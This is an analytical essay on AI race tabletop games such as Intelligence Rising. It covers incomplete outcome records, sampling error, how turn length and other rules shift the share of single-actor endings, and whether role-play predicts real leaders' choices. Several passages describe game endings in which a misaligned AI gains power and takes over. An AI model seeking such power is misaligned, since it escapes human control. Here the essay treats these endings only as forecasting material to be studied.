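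The facilitators wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, or roughly 11, and these could narrow the gap without relying on assumptions. If none of those games also had a form, and every report described the ending clearly, the number of undocumented games would fall from 26 to 15 and the gap would fall to 35 points. The reports would not narrow the gap if all of those games already had forms.

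Facilitators' memories could fill some of the remaining gaps, and the ten games with more than one facilitator could show how reliable those memories are. Each facilitator could separately write down how those games ended. If their accounts agreed on nearly all ten, their recollections of the 33 games that only one of them saw would be more credible. The test is imperfect because they may have discussed the shared games at the time and may remember that discussion rather than the game itself.

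The forms may also be unclear. A form might record that China "won" but not whether anyone could still resist. Each game whose form can't be classified would add one to the 26 missing games.

### Sampling error and the three facilitators

Even a complete tally of what happened in these 43 games would not establish how often the game produces a dominant actor, because another 43 groups playing by the same rules would make different choices and roll different numbers.

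If none of the 43 games had ended with a single dominant actor, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence would be about 6.7%, or one game in 15. This is only a benchmark, because some games did end with one bloc on top. The limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no such endings in 43 independent games, (1 − p)^43, falls to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives a quick approximation, in this case 7%. If only the 17 games with forms were available and none had a single-actor ending, the limit would be 16%.

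Sampling error is larger when the share is closer to half. For a share of 50% in 43 independent games, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the long-run share could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

But the games are not independent. Three people ran them all, and each used his own judgement to decide many of the outcomes. If one facilitator makes theft easy, leaders will tend to lose their advantage in all his games. Two games with the same facilitator therefore provide less information than two games with different facilitators.

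Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, written ρ. At 0 the facilitator makes no difference to the ending, and at 1 all the games that a facilitator runs end the same way. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that each game had one facilitator and that the three ran equal numbers, so that each ran m = 43/3, or about 14.3 games. The number of independent games that would carry the same information is:

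43 / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is 43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.2) = 43 / 3.67, or about 12. The 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody has published outcomes by facilitator. The table gives the results for other values, including the upper limit on the true rate if none of the games had a single-actor ending:

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent games | Upper limit after no single-actor endings |
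|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 39% |

The simplification overstates how much information the record contains. Because the facilitators shared ten games, more pairs of games had a facilitator in common than the formula assumes. If every such pair had a correlation of 0.2, the 43 games would provide only about as much information as 8 independent games.

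The games are linked in other ways. Gruetzemacher ran games for American think tanks on 10 and 11 July 2023, and he and Fox ran conference games in Sweden on 21 and 22 April that year. Players at the same event are likely to share assumptions about AI. The facilitators also habitually compare notes, which would make even games with different facilitators more alike.

More games run by the same three facilitators would add little information. At a correlation of 0.2 between games with the same facilitator, even a thousand games would provide no more information than 15 independent ones (3/0.2). Spreading the original 43 games equally among ten facilitators would provide as much information as about 26 independent games. An organiser who wants a reliable estimate of the outcome share should therefore recruit more facilitators before scheduling more games.

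### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Wargamers have published much better counts on other subjects. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of a CSIS wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Every run used the same rules. The designers based some rules on past operations, such as the Normandy landings, and others on weapons data, so combat results did not depend on anyone's judgement during play.

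The team also defined three possible outcomes. China won if its troops on the island outnumbered Taiwan's and it held enough ports and airports to bring in the rest of its army. China lost if most of its landing fleet was gone and it had not captured enough ports or airports to continue. Anything in between was a stalemate, which the team classified as trending towards China, trending against it or indeterminate. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. When the result was unclear, the staff sometimes played a few more turns after the players had left, and they made the final classification themselves.

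The base scenario used the most likely value for each assumption. Other runs changed some of the assumptions, for example by delaying the American response or by supposing that an important American missile could not hit ships. Cancian and colleagues report the outcomes separately for each type of scenario:

| Scenario | Runs listed in the appendix | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate trending against China |
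| Pessimistic for Taiwan | 18 | 3 Chinese defeats, 7 stalemates trending against China, 2 indeterminate, 3 trending towards China |
| Optimistic for Taiwan | 1 | Chinese defeat |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | Chinese victory |
| Ragnarok (American forces cannot use bases in Japan) | 1 | Chinese victory |

The results need to be counted separately for each kind of scenario. China won 2 of the 24 runs, or 8%, but that figure mostly reflects which scenarios the team chose to play. The team created Ragnarok to find out what China would need to win against American intervention, and playing it ten more times would probably have raised China's share a great deal. The team also ran many pessimistic scenarios to test whether the base result would survive less favourable assumptions. China suffered a clear defeat in 2 of the 3 base runs but in only 3 of the 18 pessimistic ones, and pooling the runs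 would hide that difference.

Even this record has gaps. The results chapter refers to both 19 and 18 pessimistic runs, and it describes two optimistic runs where the appendix lists one. The table gives outcomes for only 15 of the 18 pessimistic runs. The missing three were presumably stalemates, because the chapter describes every pessimistic run except the three defeats as undecided. Stalemates trending towards China therefore made up between 3 and 6 of the 18, or 17% to 33%. The appendix can't narrow this range because it lists each run's assumptions but not its outcome. Still, the range is 17 percentage points wide, compared with 60 for Intelligence Rising.

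Three base runs are also very few, so the usual 95% confidence interval for two defeats in three runs is wide, from 9% to 99%. The explanation given with the count is stronger evidence than the count itself. In every base run, China lost at least 90% of its landing fleet, which left its troops ashore dependent on supplies from the air. Readers who doubt the result can examine the assumptions about missiles and ships behind it.

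CSIS has since used the approach again, running a game about a Chinese blockade 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*. Wargamers can also count disasters. A report on nuclear escalation over Taiwan, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), records three runs that ended in nuclear catastrophe.

### What an AI race exercise would have to record

An AI race game has no landing fleet to count, and its facilitators will always need more judgement than a wargame about ships and missiles. But most of what makes the CSIS count useful is record-keeping, which any exercise could copy. For every run, including those that the group abandoned, the organisers would need to write down:

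- the version of the rules and the starting conditions, including who was ahead and by how much;
- the facilitator, the type of group and how many players had played before;
- the ending, in categories fixed before the first run and counted both by company and by bloc;
- the route to dominance, if one actor had it, such as a cyberattack, a war or the first safe system;
- the AI's real goals and who controlled it when play stopped, even if the players never found out;
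- the rulings and dice rolls that decided the ending, with the odds the facilitator set;
- the direction in which an unresolved game was heading, and the reasons for thinking so.

Someone other than the facilitator should classify each run's ending from the notes, and a second person should classify at least some of the runs without seeing the first person's answers. The organisers should then publish a table with one row per run, showing the ending next to the assumptions. Readers who disagree about what counts as a bloc, or about whether an AI takeover belongs in the total, could use it to recalculate the shares without relying on anyone's memory.

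## How rules and starting conditions change the share of single-actor endings

Even a complete record of endings would partly reflect how the games were designed. Two designers who agree on how fast each side is advancing and how dangerous the technology is can still write rules that produce very different shares of single-actor endings. The effect of turn length is the easiest to calculate.

### Turn length and ties

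Suppose three equal teams are each one step away from the top technology. Each has a probability p of reaching it in a given turn, independently of the others, and the game stops at the first turn in which anyone succeeds. The chance that one particular team succeeds while the other two fail is p(1 − p)². Any of the three could be that team, which makes the chance of exactly one success 3p(1 − p)². The game continues only if all three fail, with probability (1 − p)³. The chance that a finished game has a sole first finisher is therefore:

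3p(1 − p)² / (1 − (1 − p)³)

With two-year turns, as in Intelligence Rising, and p = 0.5, one team finishes first alone in 43% of games (0.375 / 0.875). Two teams tie in another 43%, and all three tie in 14%.

If each two-year turn is split into eight three-month turns, about as long as a round in the AI Futures exercises, the formula gives 91%. A team with a 50% chance of success over two years has an 8.3% chance in each quarter, because the probability of eight failures in a row is then 0.917⁸, or 50%. The teams are as fast as before, but the two-year turn treats two successes as simultaneous even if they are 20 months apart.

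| Length of a turn | Each team's chance per turn | Chance of a sole first finisher |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 65% | 25% |
| Two years | 50% | 43% |
| One year | 29% | 68% |
| Six months | 16% | 83% |
| Three months | 8.3% | 91% |
| One month | 2.8% | 97% |

Real games cover most of this range. *agi development role playing game*, a set of instructions for a five-round game based on Intelligence Rising, even uses three-year turns.

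This is only an illustration, and an actor that finishes first alone may not become dominant, because its rivals may catch up too soon. The chance that both rivals are still unfinished halves with every year after the first success. It is 71% after six months, 50% after one year and 25% after two. If dominance requires a six-month lead, the leader becomes dominant in 71% of games, whatever the length of a turn. A facilitator who treats every tie as a shared victory and every sole finish as dominance is implicitly assuming how long a lead dominance requires. Two-year turns give the same share of single-actor endings as requiring a lead of about 15 months, and three-month turns give the same share as requiring about a month and a half.

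Intelligence Rising games often span 10 to 14 years, according to CSER, or five to seven two-year turns. A lead of several months doesn't show up in turns that long unless the facilitator adds it, so turn length may account for part of the "winners take all" pattern in the 43 recorded games.

### Head starts, talent and chips

A starting lead makes a single-actor ending more likely. If one of the three teams gets a two-year turn to itself before the others begin, it finishes during that turn half the time. In the other half, the race proceeds as before, so the overall chance of a sole first finisher rises from 43% to 71% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43). The standard AI Futures games start from a story in which OpenBrain is already well ahead of its American rivals.

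Unequal resources have a similar effect. Suppose three teams share six units of AI talent, each unit gives one die, and a five or a six on any die is enough to finish. If every team has two units, one team finishes ahead of both others in 36% of games. If one team has four units and the others have one each, this happens in 49% of games.

In Intelligence Rising, advantages can grow because success attracts more talent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based this rule on DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose breakthroughs in 2019 were drawing researchers from elsewhere. They add that the later rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and others challenged a pure winner-takes-all view. Designers who had started after that rise might have made success attract less talent.

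Assumptions about chips also affect who can catch up. In the games, a new factory in Arizona was assumed to be producing advanced chips by 2026 or 2027. By the time Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote up their findings, the expected date was 2028, and they warned that the plant's capacity would be small. An invasion of Taiwan could therefore hurt Western companies more than it did in the games. Correcting the date would make an American lead less secure and an invasion more tempting.

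### How late the game begins

A late start leaves the trailing teams little time to catch up, so more games end with a single dominant actor if one team is clearly ahead at the start. If the teams begin level, a late start makes shared finishes more common. Either way, agreements are harder to reach because trust and verification take time to build. The AI Futures game with a worried Chinese government began about nine months before superintelligence. The free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran before they wrote fixed rules covered 4 to 16 years and began as late as 2028.

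The speed of the technology has a similar effect when the number of moves is fixed. A team in Intelligence Rising has two policy actions per turn however much the technology advances, so faster progress leaves a government with fewer actions for each new problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why they then observed companies outpacing governments in most games.

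According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the designers chose a fast pace to keep the political world familiar throughout the game. Avin and colleagues admit that they could not run a realistic role-play of politics in 2050 or 2100, and say they told players about the bias toward a fast pace in every debrief.

### Open research and theft

Open research makes it more likely that several actors finish together. In Intelligence Rising, several companies may try to build the top-level system at once after a breakthrough becomes public. The breakthrough may come from a team, or the facilitator may introduce it as an independent discovery. The facilitator's version gives every company the research it lacked, even if the leader has kept its own work secret, and can turn a likely single-actor ending into a tie.

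Theft also lowers the share of single-actor endings, unless the thief already leads in military or cyber power. If a rival gets one attempt to steal the winning system and succeeds on a roll of five or six, the share of games with a sole finisher falls from 43% to 29% with two-year turns, and from 91% to 61% with three-month turns. Companies and governments in Intelligence Rising can pool their cyber power for defence, but the defence can still fail on a dice roll. A rule that made pooled defences reliable would protect leaders.

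The point at which a game starts can also affect whether one actor ends up dominant. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, so a game that opens after the theft has a closer race than one that opens before it.

### Attacks before deployment

Some rules give rivals a chance to react between a discovery and its use. In the online game that ended with a Chinese world government, China attacked after Alphabet's breakthrough but before the company could build AGI. If a single roll had covered both the breakthrough and building AGI, Alphabet would have rolled with all its talent before anyone could respond.

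Allowing attacks makes the AI leader less likely to win, but an attack can also produce a different dominant actor, as it did in that game. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved the final stage of a game. It destroyed data centres, and the teams lost researchers and safety work and had a reason to rush. Allowing attacks may therefore replace some of the leader's victories with catastrophes or AI takeovers.

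The choice of teams affects how often attacks happen. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Adding a second American company might therefore reduce the share of single-actor endings, both by adding a contender and by making a Chinese attack more likely.

### What counts as winning

More games end with a winner when the bar for victory is low, such as the three-point lead in Intelligence Rising. Players also pursue whatever the rules reward. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power because each offers a way to win.

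The Chinese world government came about partly for this reason. The American team let Alphabet break their treaty to stop China from winning on cyber power. One American player later complained that the rules allowed one side to win or everyone to lose, but never everyone to win together. The player had realised that a rival's victory was better than a disaster for all, but kept competing because that made the game more enjoyable. A shared victory condition would probably have made the treaty more attractive and endings by agreement more common.

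In *agi development role playing game*, success depends on secret goals that the organisers write for each of four groups. Several groups can succeed together if their goals are compatible, but if two groups each want sole control, at least one must fail. The AI Futures exercises have no victory conditions, so players have no incentive to collect points. A game designer planning a longer version of The Endgame, the exercise tested in Berkeley, considered it more scientific to have no victory conditions but wanted a winner to make the game more satisfying for players.

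### Teams that merge

Mergers leave fewer independent actors, which can raise the share of single-actor endings. If two of the three equal teams in the two-year example belong to the same bloc, the chance that only one bloc finishes first is 57%, compared with a 43% chance that only one team does. A merger between the main rivals lowers that share, because a joint project that both sides accept counts as an agreement ending.

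In Intelligence Rising, a single merger can decide the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of China nationalising Baidu and gaining enough cyber power for a decisive advantage. An American government that tries the same thing faces extra checks. Removing them would make American blocs easier to form and would probably increase the share of single-actor endings when each bloc counts as one actor.

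### Dice for safety and for the AI's goals

The effect of an unsafe system depends on the facilitator's account of what it does. Suppose that each system in the turn-length example has a 70% chance of being safe, that one unsafe system is enough to ruin the ending, and that a sole finisher with a safe system always becomes dominant. The share of single-actor endings is then:

| Turn length | If an unsafe system destroys everyone | If an unsafe system takes over |
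|---|---|---|
| Two years | 30% | 74% |
| Three months | 64% | 96% |

The teams' speed and the safety of each system are the same in all four cases. The difference between 30% and 96% comes entirely from the length of a turn and the story told after a failed roll.

When players roll for an AI's safety or values also matters. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes at the end. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls that his first task was to roll for his character's values. An early roll gives a misaligned AI several rounds to gain power, but it also gives people time to notice and stop it. Whether an early roll makes takeovers more likely therefore depends on how well the humans can test the AI and how easily it can persuade them.

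Designers can also make AI takeovers more likely by making the AI strong. The designer of the longer Endgame wants the AI players to mostly watch at first, then gain abilities until they are almost unstoppable. A high share of takeovers would mainly result from that choice, which reflects a common fear about superintelligence.

### The facilitator's discretion

Even small rulings by the facilitator can raise or lower the share of single-actor endings. If the facilitator lets a theft succeed on a roll of four as well as a five or six, the share of sole finishers in the two-year example falls from 29% to 21%.

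Results in the free-form games depended heavily on what Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". They tried to improve this model by following AI research, and asked players in the debrief to record any disagreement with the rulings. If players regularly disputed the rulings that produced a winner, an analyst could help measure the facilitator's influence by checking whether a different ruling would have changed the ending.

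A game without dice still depends on the game master's judgement. *Contrary Sim*, a game for five teams presented on the page *Contrary Research Retreat*, uses an AI game master that processes all the teams' decisions together and narrates the results. Its designers say that strategy and negotiation decide the outcome, not luck. But a game master that always judges the same strategies to be effective could favour the same side in every run. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists opaque adjudication among the ways that wargames run with language models can fail.

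### The 2020 cast and the 2026 frontier

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Of these three companies, only Google, through its parent company Alphabet, is part of the usual cast of Intelligence Rising. Anthropic did not exist when the designers chose that cast in 2020.

The number of companies alone can change the result. With two equal companies, two-year turns and p = 0.5, one company finishes first alone in 67% of games. With four companies, this falls to 27%. If three of the four are American and one is Chinese, a single bloc finishes first in 53% of games, the American bloc in 47% and the Chinese bloc in 7% (figures are rounded). With one company each, the two blocs would have equal chances. The usual cast of one company per bloc therefore makes it too easy for one company to finish alone and gives China too large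 a share of the victories, at least if every company is equally capable.

The Chinese companies' lag would increase the American advantage, but only if the turns are short enough to show it. The pace that the designers set in 2020 held up well through 2024, but a two-year turn is now too long to separate a leader from a follower that is only months behind. A lag of that length also matters more as AI takes over a growing share of research at the leading companies, because developers can make more progress in the same number of months.

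Adding open-model companies or start-ups to a game also makes it harder to judge whether one company dominates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it difficult to model companies that release their models openly, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral. If anyone can download a model only months behind the best, fewer actors will fall far behind. The researchers also doubted that start-ups could keep competing without larger partners, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon for Anthropic. A designer who adds start-ups as teams must decide whether a partner could cut off a start-up's computing power. If so, a start-up that looks independent may not be able to dominate other actors.

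### When simplified rules are good enough

The designers argue that simplified rules make it easier to see how one event leads to another. Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in free-form games because the scenarios varied so much, and they expected a more constrained game to reveal them. CSER adds that fixed rules made sessions more consistent and let less experienced people take part fully. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the small number of actors by arguing that a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI, although they think a larger wargame with more actors would be worthwhile. They never meant to persuade players that the game's pace was accurate.

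This defence works for a pattern that the rules did not force on the players, especially if the pattern also appears under different rules. For example, negotiations begin too late both in games with two-year turns and in games with turns of a few months. The refusal to delay deployment is less certain, because the rules allowed teams to wait but rewarded them for finishing. The finding would be much stronger if players still refused to wait in a version without victory conditions.

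A simplification can reveal a real mechanism and still make it happen far too often in the game, so the defence does not hold for the outcome share. Two-year turns correctly allow close rivals to both reach the top level, but they greatly exaggerate how often the rivals do so at the same time.

The problem with turn length has a simple remedy. When two teams finish in the same two-year turn, the facilitator could roll an eight-sided die for each team to decide in which quarter it finished. The two rolls would match only one time in eight. Otherwise, the facilitator would have to decide what the first team could do with its lead before the second caught up.

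## Whether choices made in games predict choices made by real leaders

Better rules can stop a game from exaggerating ties, but they can't make the people at the table decide as a president or a chief executive would. Someone who reads single-actor endings in 30% of runs as a 30% chance of dominance is relying on an argument like this:

1. The rules capture the main ways in which events could lead to each ending.
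2. The players choose as real leaders would in the same position.
3. The runs cover the possible worlds in proportion to how likely those worlds are.
4. Therefore, the share of runs with a single-actor ending is close to the probability that one actor will dominate.

Changing only the length of a turn can shift the share of games that end with one dominant actor by tens of percentage points, so the claim about the rules is already in doubt. Even with perfect rules, the conclusion would not hold if players attacked more readily than presidents do, or if organisers staged only one kind of race. Researchers have compared role-players' choices with real decisions, but not in contests over AI.

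### Role-players, game theorists and real conflicts

When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in simulated markets. The executives behaved so differently in the game from what they expected of the real market that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said the exercise had predicted the future and that ignoring it had been costly.

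Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, then tests role-play more formally on six real conflicts, most of them disguised. The conflicts included a strike by American football players, a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's argument over new plants. Participants were given a short list of decisions and had to pick the one the parties had actually made.

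Some participants, mostly students, read about a conflict and used their judgement to predict the outcome. Another 21 were game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, who spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict on average. Others, also mostly students, role-played the conflicts. Each person received a role and then a description of the conflict. The players met in character and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Green treated each role-playing group's decision as a forecast.

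The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time. The game theorists beat the role-players in only one conflict, where a drug company's board made its decision with no opponent present.

Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict, and dropped the drug company because its conflict involved no interaction. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right for the resulting eight conflicts:

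| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
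| Iraq and Syria over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight cases. If it had been no better than the game theorists, its chance of beating them in all eight would have been 1 in 256. Experience did not help the theorists, since those with less than five years were right slightly more often than the rest.

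The water dispute comes closest to a race between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Saudi Arabia brought the two governments together. In nine of the ten role-plays, the students reached the real outcome, in which Syria released more water and there was no war.

A plausible explanation is that role-players don't have to work out in advance how each side will respond to the other, because they can make an offer and see what happens. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) objects that players must imagine circumstances they are not in and decide what to do, although people cannot predict their own decisions in such circumstances. Role-playing partly answers this objection, since Green's players were reacting to a real person. The objection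 has more force when someone playing a president has to imagine commanding a superintelligence, because the other players cannot provide that experience.

### How far eight conflicts can carry the argument

The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-play results that Green used in 2002. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong's commentary on that study, argued that its remaining biases favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger than the study showed. Green's reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), defended his conclusion against other commentators. In 2005, Green still knew of no comparison of this kind except his own and Armstrong's.

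The 105 role-plays in the table also cover only eight conflicts. Green found that the most common role-play result was right in seven of them, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. With so few conflicts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the role-play success rate runs from 47% to almost 100%, and that assumes the eight were a random sample of conflicts, which they were not.

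Picking the most likely outcome is also easier than estimating its probability. Six of the ten groups that played the football dispute produced the long strike that really happened, but the dispute happened only once, so nobody can say whether the strike's probability was 60%. As a rough check across all eight conflicts, if the share of groups producing each outcome had been its true probability, the most common outcome would have been right in about five. It was right in seven, so the shares may have understated how likely the most common outcome was, but the difference is small enough to be luck.

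The experiments were easier than an AI race game in two other ways. First, the real decision was always on the list, and in six of the eight conflicts someone had compiled the list after the dispute was over. Second, each role-play ended in a single decision. If an ending depended on five decisions in a row, and players got each one right 62% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all five right in only 9% of runs. They might get the ending right more often, because different choices can lead to the same ending. Still, accuracy over one afternoon's bargaining is weak evidence of accuracy over ten years of game time.

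Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, tested another method that might serve as a check on games. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, more often than experts who used no formal method but less often than role-play. For an AI race, similar enough past contests would be hard to find.

### Low stakes, senior players and nuclear restraint

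Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke, who thought that no one could reproduce the strain on a commander deciding in combat. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, makes the same point about policymakers. It is a leap to assume that players think as leaders would under the stress of a decision that could destroy cities and kill millions.

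Cold War wargames suggest that low stakes do not make players reckless. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of wargames in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war, and found that they decided against nuclear attacks. The 26 games were held between 1958 and 1972, according to a review by Ludvik (2019), *Article Review 120*. Players cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, lack of military need in 9, their country's reputation in 8 and ethical objections in only 3.

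In one of these games, the designers had made small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk to use, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. An organiser of Cold War games gave a similar account in an interview archived by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster. He had expected to design crises that escalated to the brink of nuclear war easily, but after many games almost nothing had happened at the headquarters of the American bomber force, where he had expected the important decisions to be made.

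This restraint matches history, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the match is informative only if the players were really tempted to use one. Ludvik points out that the published material describes most of the scenarios in a few words. A game about a crisis in Poland, for example, might have involved a war between the alliances, or only a Soviet intervention like those in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, when Western forces did not intervene. He also finds about a quarter of the classifications of players' reasons debatable.

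Rank also mattered, as students who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. This seems to conflict with Green's results, in which students predicted the decisions of managers, union leaders and dictators rather well. One possible explanation is that most people have some experience of bargaining over money or status, while few have had to think seriously about starting a nuclear war.

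If so, AI race games with few officials among the players predict negotiation more reliably than attacks. Real governments might attack the leader of an AI race less often than players did in Intelligence Rising, which would let more leaders finish and could raise the share of single-actor endings. But a state that expects a rival's AI to dominate it forever has a stronger motive to attack than most of the officials in Pauly's games probably had. Those officials' reasons for not attacking also apply less well to cyberattacks, because a government that can hide its role has less to fear from retaliation and a bad reputation.

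Academics who defend wargaming accept some of these limits. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend games for studying events that are rare or otherwise hard to observe. They emphasise ecological validity, or how closely behaviour in a test resembles behaviour outside it. In Tecott's summary, they give four reasons to expect it: games absorb their players, can include senior people, let players interact, and make players face the consequences of their decisions.

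AI race games seldom have all four features. RAND's exercises have no rival team and no consequences, while Intelligence Rising's players had little experience in government.

Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors prefer to use games to explain outcomes, not to predict them. Tecott thinks this undersells the method. She argues that if repeated, controlled games show that one factor makes an outcome more likely, researchers have learned something about probabilities in the real world. Her argument would support a comparison such as "talks that start earlier succeed more often" much more readily than a share such as 30%, because an error that affects both sets of games equally can leave the comparison correct while making the share wrong.

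### Players who already worry about AI

Most Intelligence Rising players already cared about AI risk, partly because the game spread by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that new players knew more about AI safety as the four years went on, so the later games are not quite comparable with the earlier ones.

A role can change how people think. Green describes an experiment in which half the participants prepared to represent one side of a legal dispute and half the other. Both halves read the same material, but they disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. A safety researcher who plays a chief executive may similarly start to see a delay as an opportunity for the competitor, so such players don't necessarily make the games too cautious. If they do, it is more worrying that no team delayed its most powerful system, because ordinary executives would presumably be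 even less willing to wait.

The same background could also make players more aggressive, because they are more likely than most to have heard the argument that the first superintelligence could give its owner permanent control. A president whose advisers regard AI as an important but ordinary technology might never consider attacking a rival to keep it from gaining that control.

The way players portray China may also be a poor guide to how its leaders would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Chinese teams typically behaved more predictably than American ones, funded safety research and raised the subject with American companies. This may be a fair guess about Beijing, but it may also reflect how Western players who worry about AI act when the rules don't make them face elections. Tecott lists the difficulty of representing an adversary's thinking among the main obstacles to applying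 a game's results outside the game.

Some of these biases raise the share of single-actor endings and others lower it, but nobody has measured their effect. An organiser could measure it by running the same version of a game with separate groups of players, such as safety researchers, business executives who doubt the risk, retired officials and China specialists. If the share of single-actor endings were similar across groups, the players' backgrounds would matter less than critics fear.

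### Worlds that nobody plays

Even if players chose exactly as leaders would, the share of games ending with one dominant actor would still be misleading if the organisers staged some starting positions more often than they are likely to occur. For example, suppose the rivals start level in 40 of 50 games and one starts clearly ahead in the other 10. If 8 of the first group (20%) and 7 of the second (70%) end with one dominant actor, the overall share is 15 in 50, or 30%. But if the two starting positions are equally likely in reality, the right figure is the average of 20% and 70%, which is 45%. If a clear leader at the start is only 10% likely, the figure is 25%.

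An analyst can make this correction if the organisers record each game's starting position and estimate how likely each position is. Those estimates have to come from outside the games.

Nobody can make such a correction for worlds that never occurred to anyone. Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who designed games for the American government, wrote that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He meant this as an argument in favour of games, as the longer passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2020) shows. A strategist working alone is limited to their own ideas, while an opponent may do something the strategist would never have thought of. Critics can also use Schelling's point against any claim that a set of runs covers the future.

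In the Intelligence Rising game that ended with a Chinese world government, Alphabet's move surprised even the facilitator, who had helped design the game. Players can therefore introduce possibilities that the designers missed. But they can't introduce one that nobody in the room would think of, and people who read the same books and blogs probably share many blind spots.

Futures that nobody has imagined can greatly affect the probability that one actor dominates. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a future, and that the games represent all other futures perfectly, with half of the games ending in dominance by one actor. The imagined futures then contribute 40 percentage points to the probability of dominance, and the unimagined ones could add between 0 and 20. The true probability is between 40% and 60%, and running more games with the same kind of players would not narrow that range.

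Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what is unknown about a problem. Drawing on work by John Hanley, he distinguishes known kinds of chance, such as a dice roll, from uncertainty about an opponent's choices. Hanley calls the hardest case structural indeterminacy, where people understand the problem too poorly to describe it in those terms. War is like this, in Rubel's view, and so is a contest over a technology that nobody has built. He concludes that a game can indicate possibilities and potential links between cause and effect, but can never be truly predictive.

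Rubel still thinks games can be useful. A decision-maker who understands those links should do better than one who is guessing, and some of what people learn in a game is true. In one homeland security exercise, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster. It had assumed the help would arrive automatically.

He also observes that parts of a game can be real. When players in separate rooms send orders over a network, they are actually commanding and communicating, even though the battle is imaginary. Players in AI race games really do misread drafts, run out of time and fail to trust one another, but the theft of a model is only simulated. This is another reason to trust the finding that talks start too late more than any finding about how often theft lets a rival catch up.

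### Three storylines and the events of 2026

At first sight, early evidence from events in 2026 seems to contradict three patterns from the Intelligence Rising games.

In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. No team in the 43 games had delayed its most powerful system over an imminent safety concern, so Anthropic appears to have been more careful than the players.

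The two decisions were quite different, however. In the game, the system is radically transformative AI, and deploying it may decide the whole contest. Mythos Preview was a powerful product in a race that was still going on. Anthropic said it was worried about what other people might do with the model, while the game's safety roll concerns whether the system itself is safe. Anthropic also gave up much less by restricting access than it would have by stopping, since selected organisations could still use the model. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class for general use with added safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The episode is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes limit a release, but it doesn't show what a company would do if waiting might mean losing everything.

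Government action in June is a better test. In most of the games, governments fell behind the companies and made reactive policies. On 12 June, three days after that release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events as part of a de facto licensing system.

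Washington intervened quickly, but it was still reacting. A team in the game could hardly react as quickly, because it can respond to a rival's move only in the next turn, two years later. Governments in the games therefore seem slow partly because the turns are so long.

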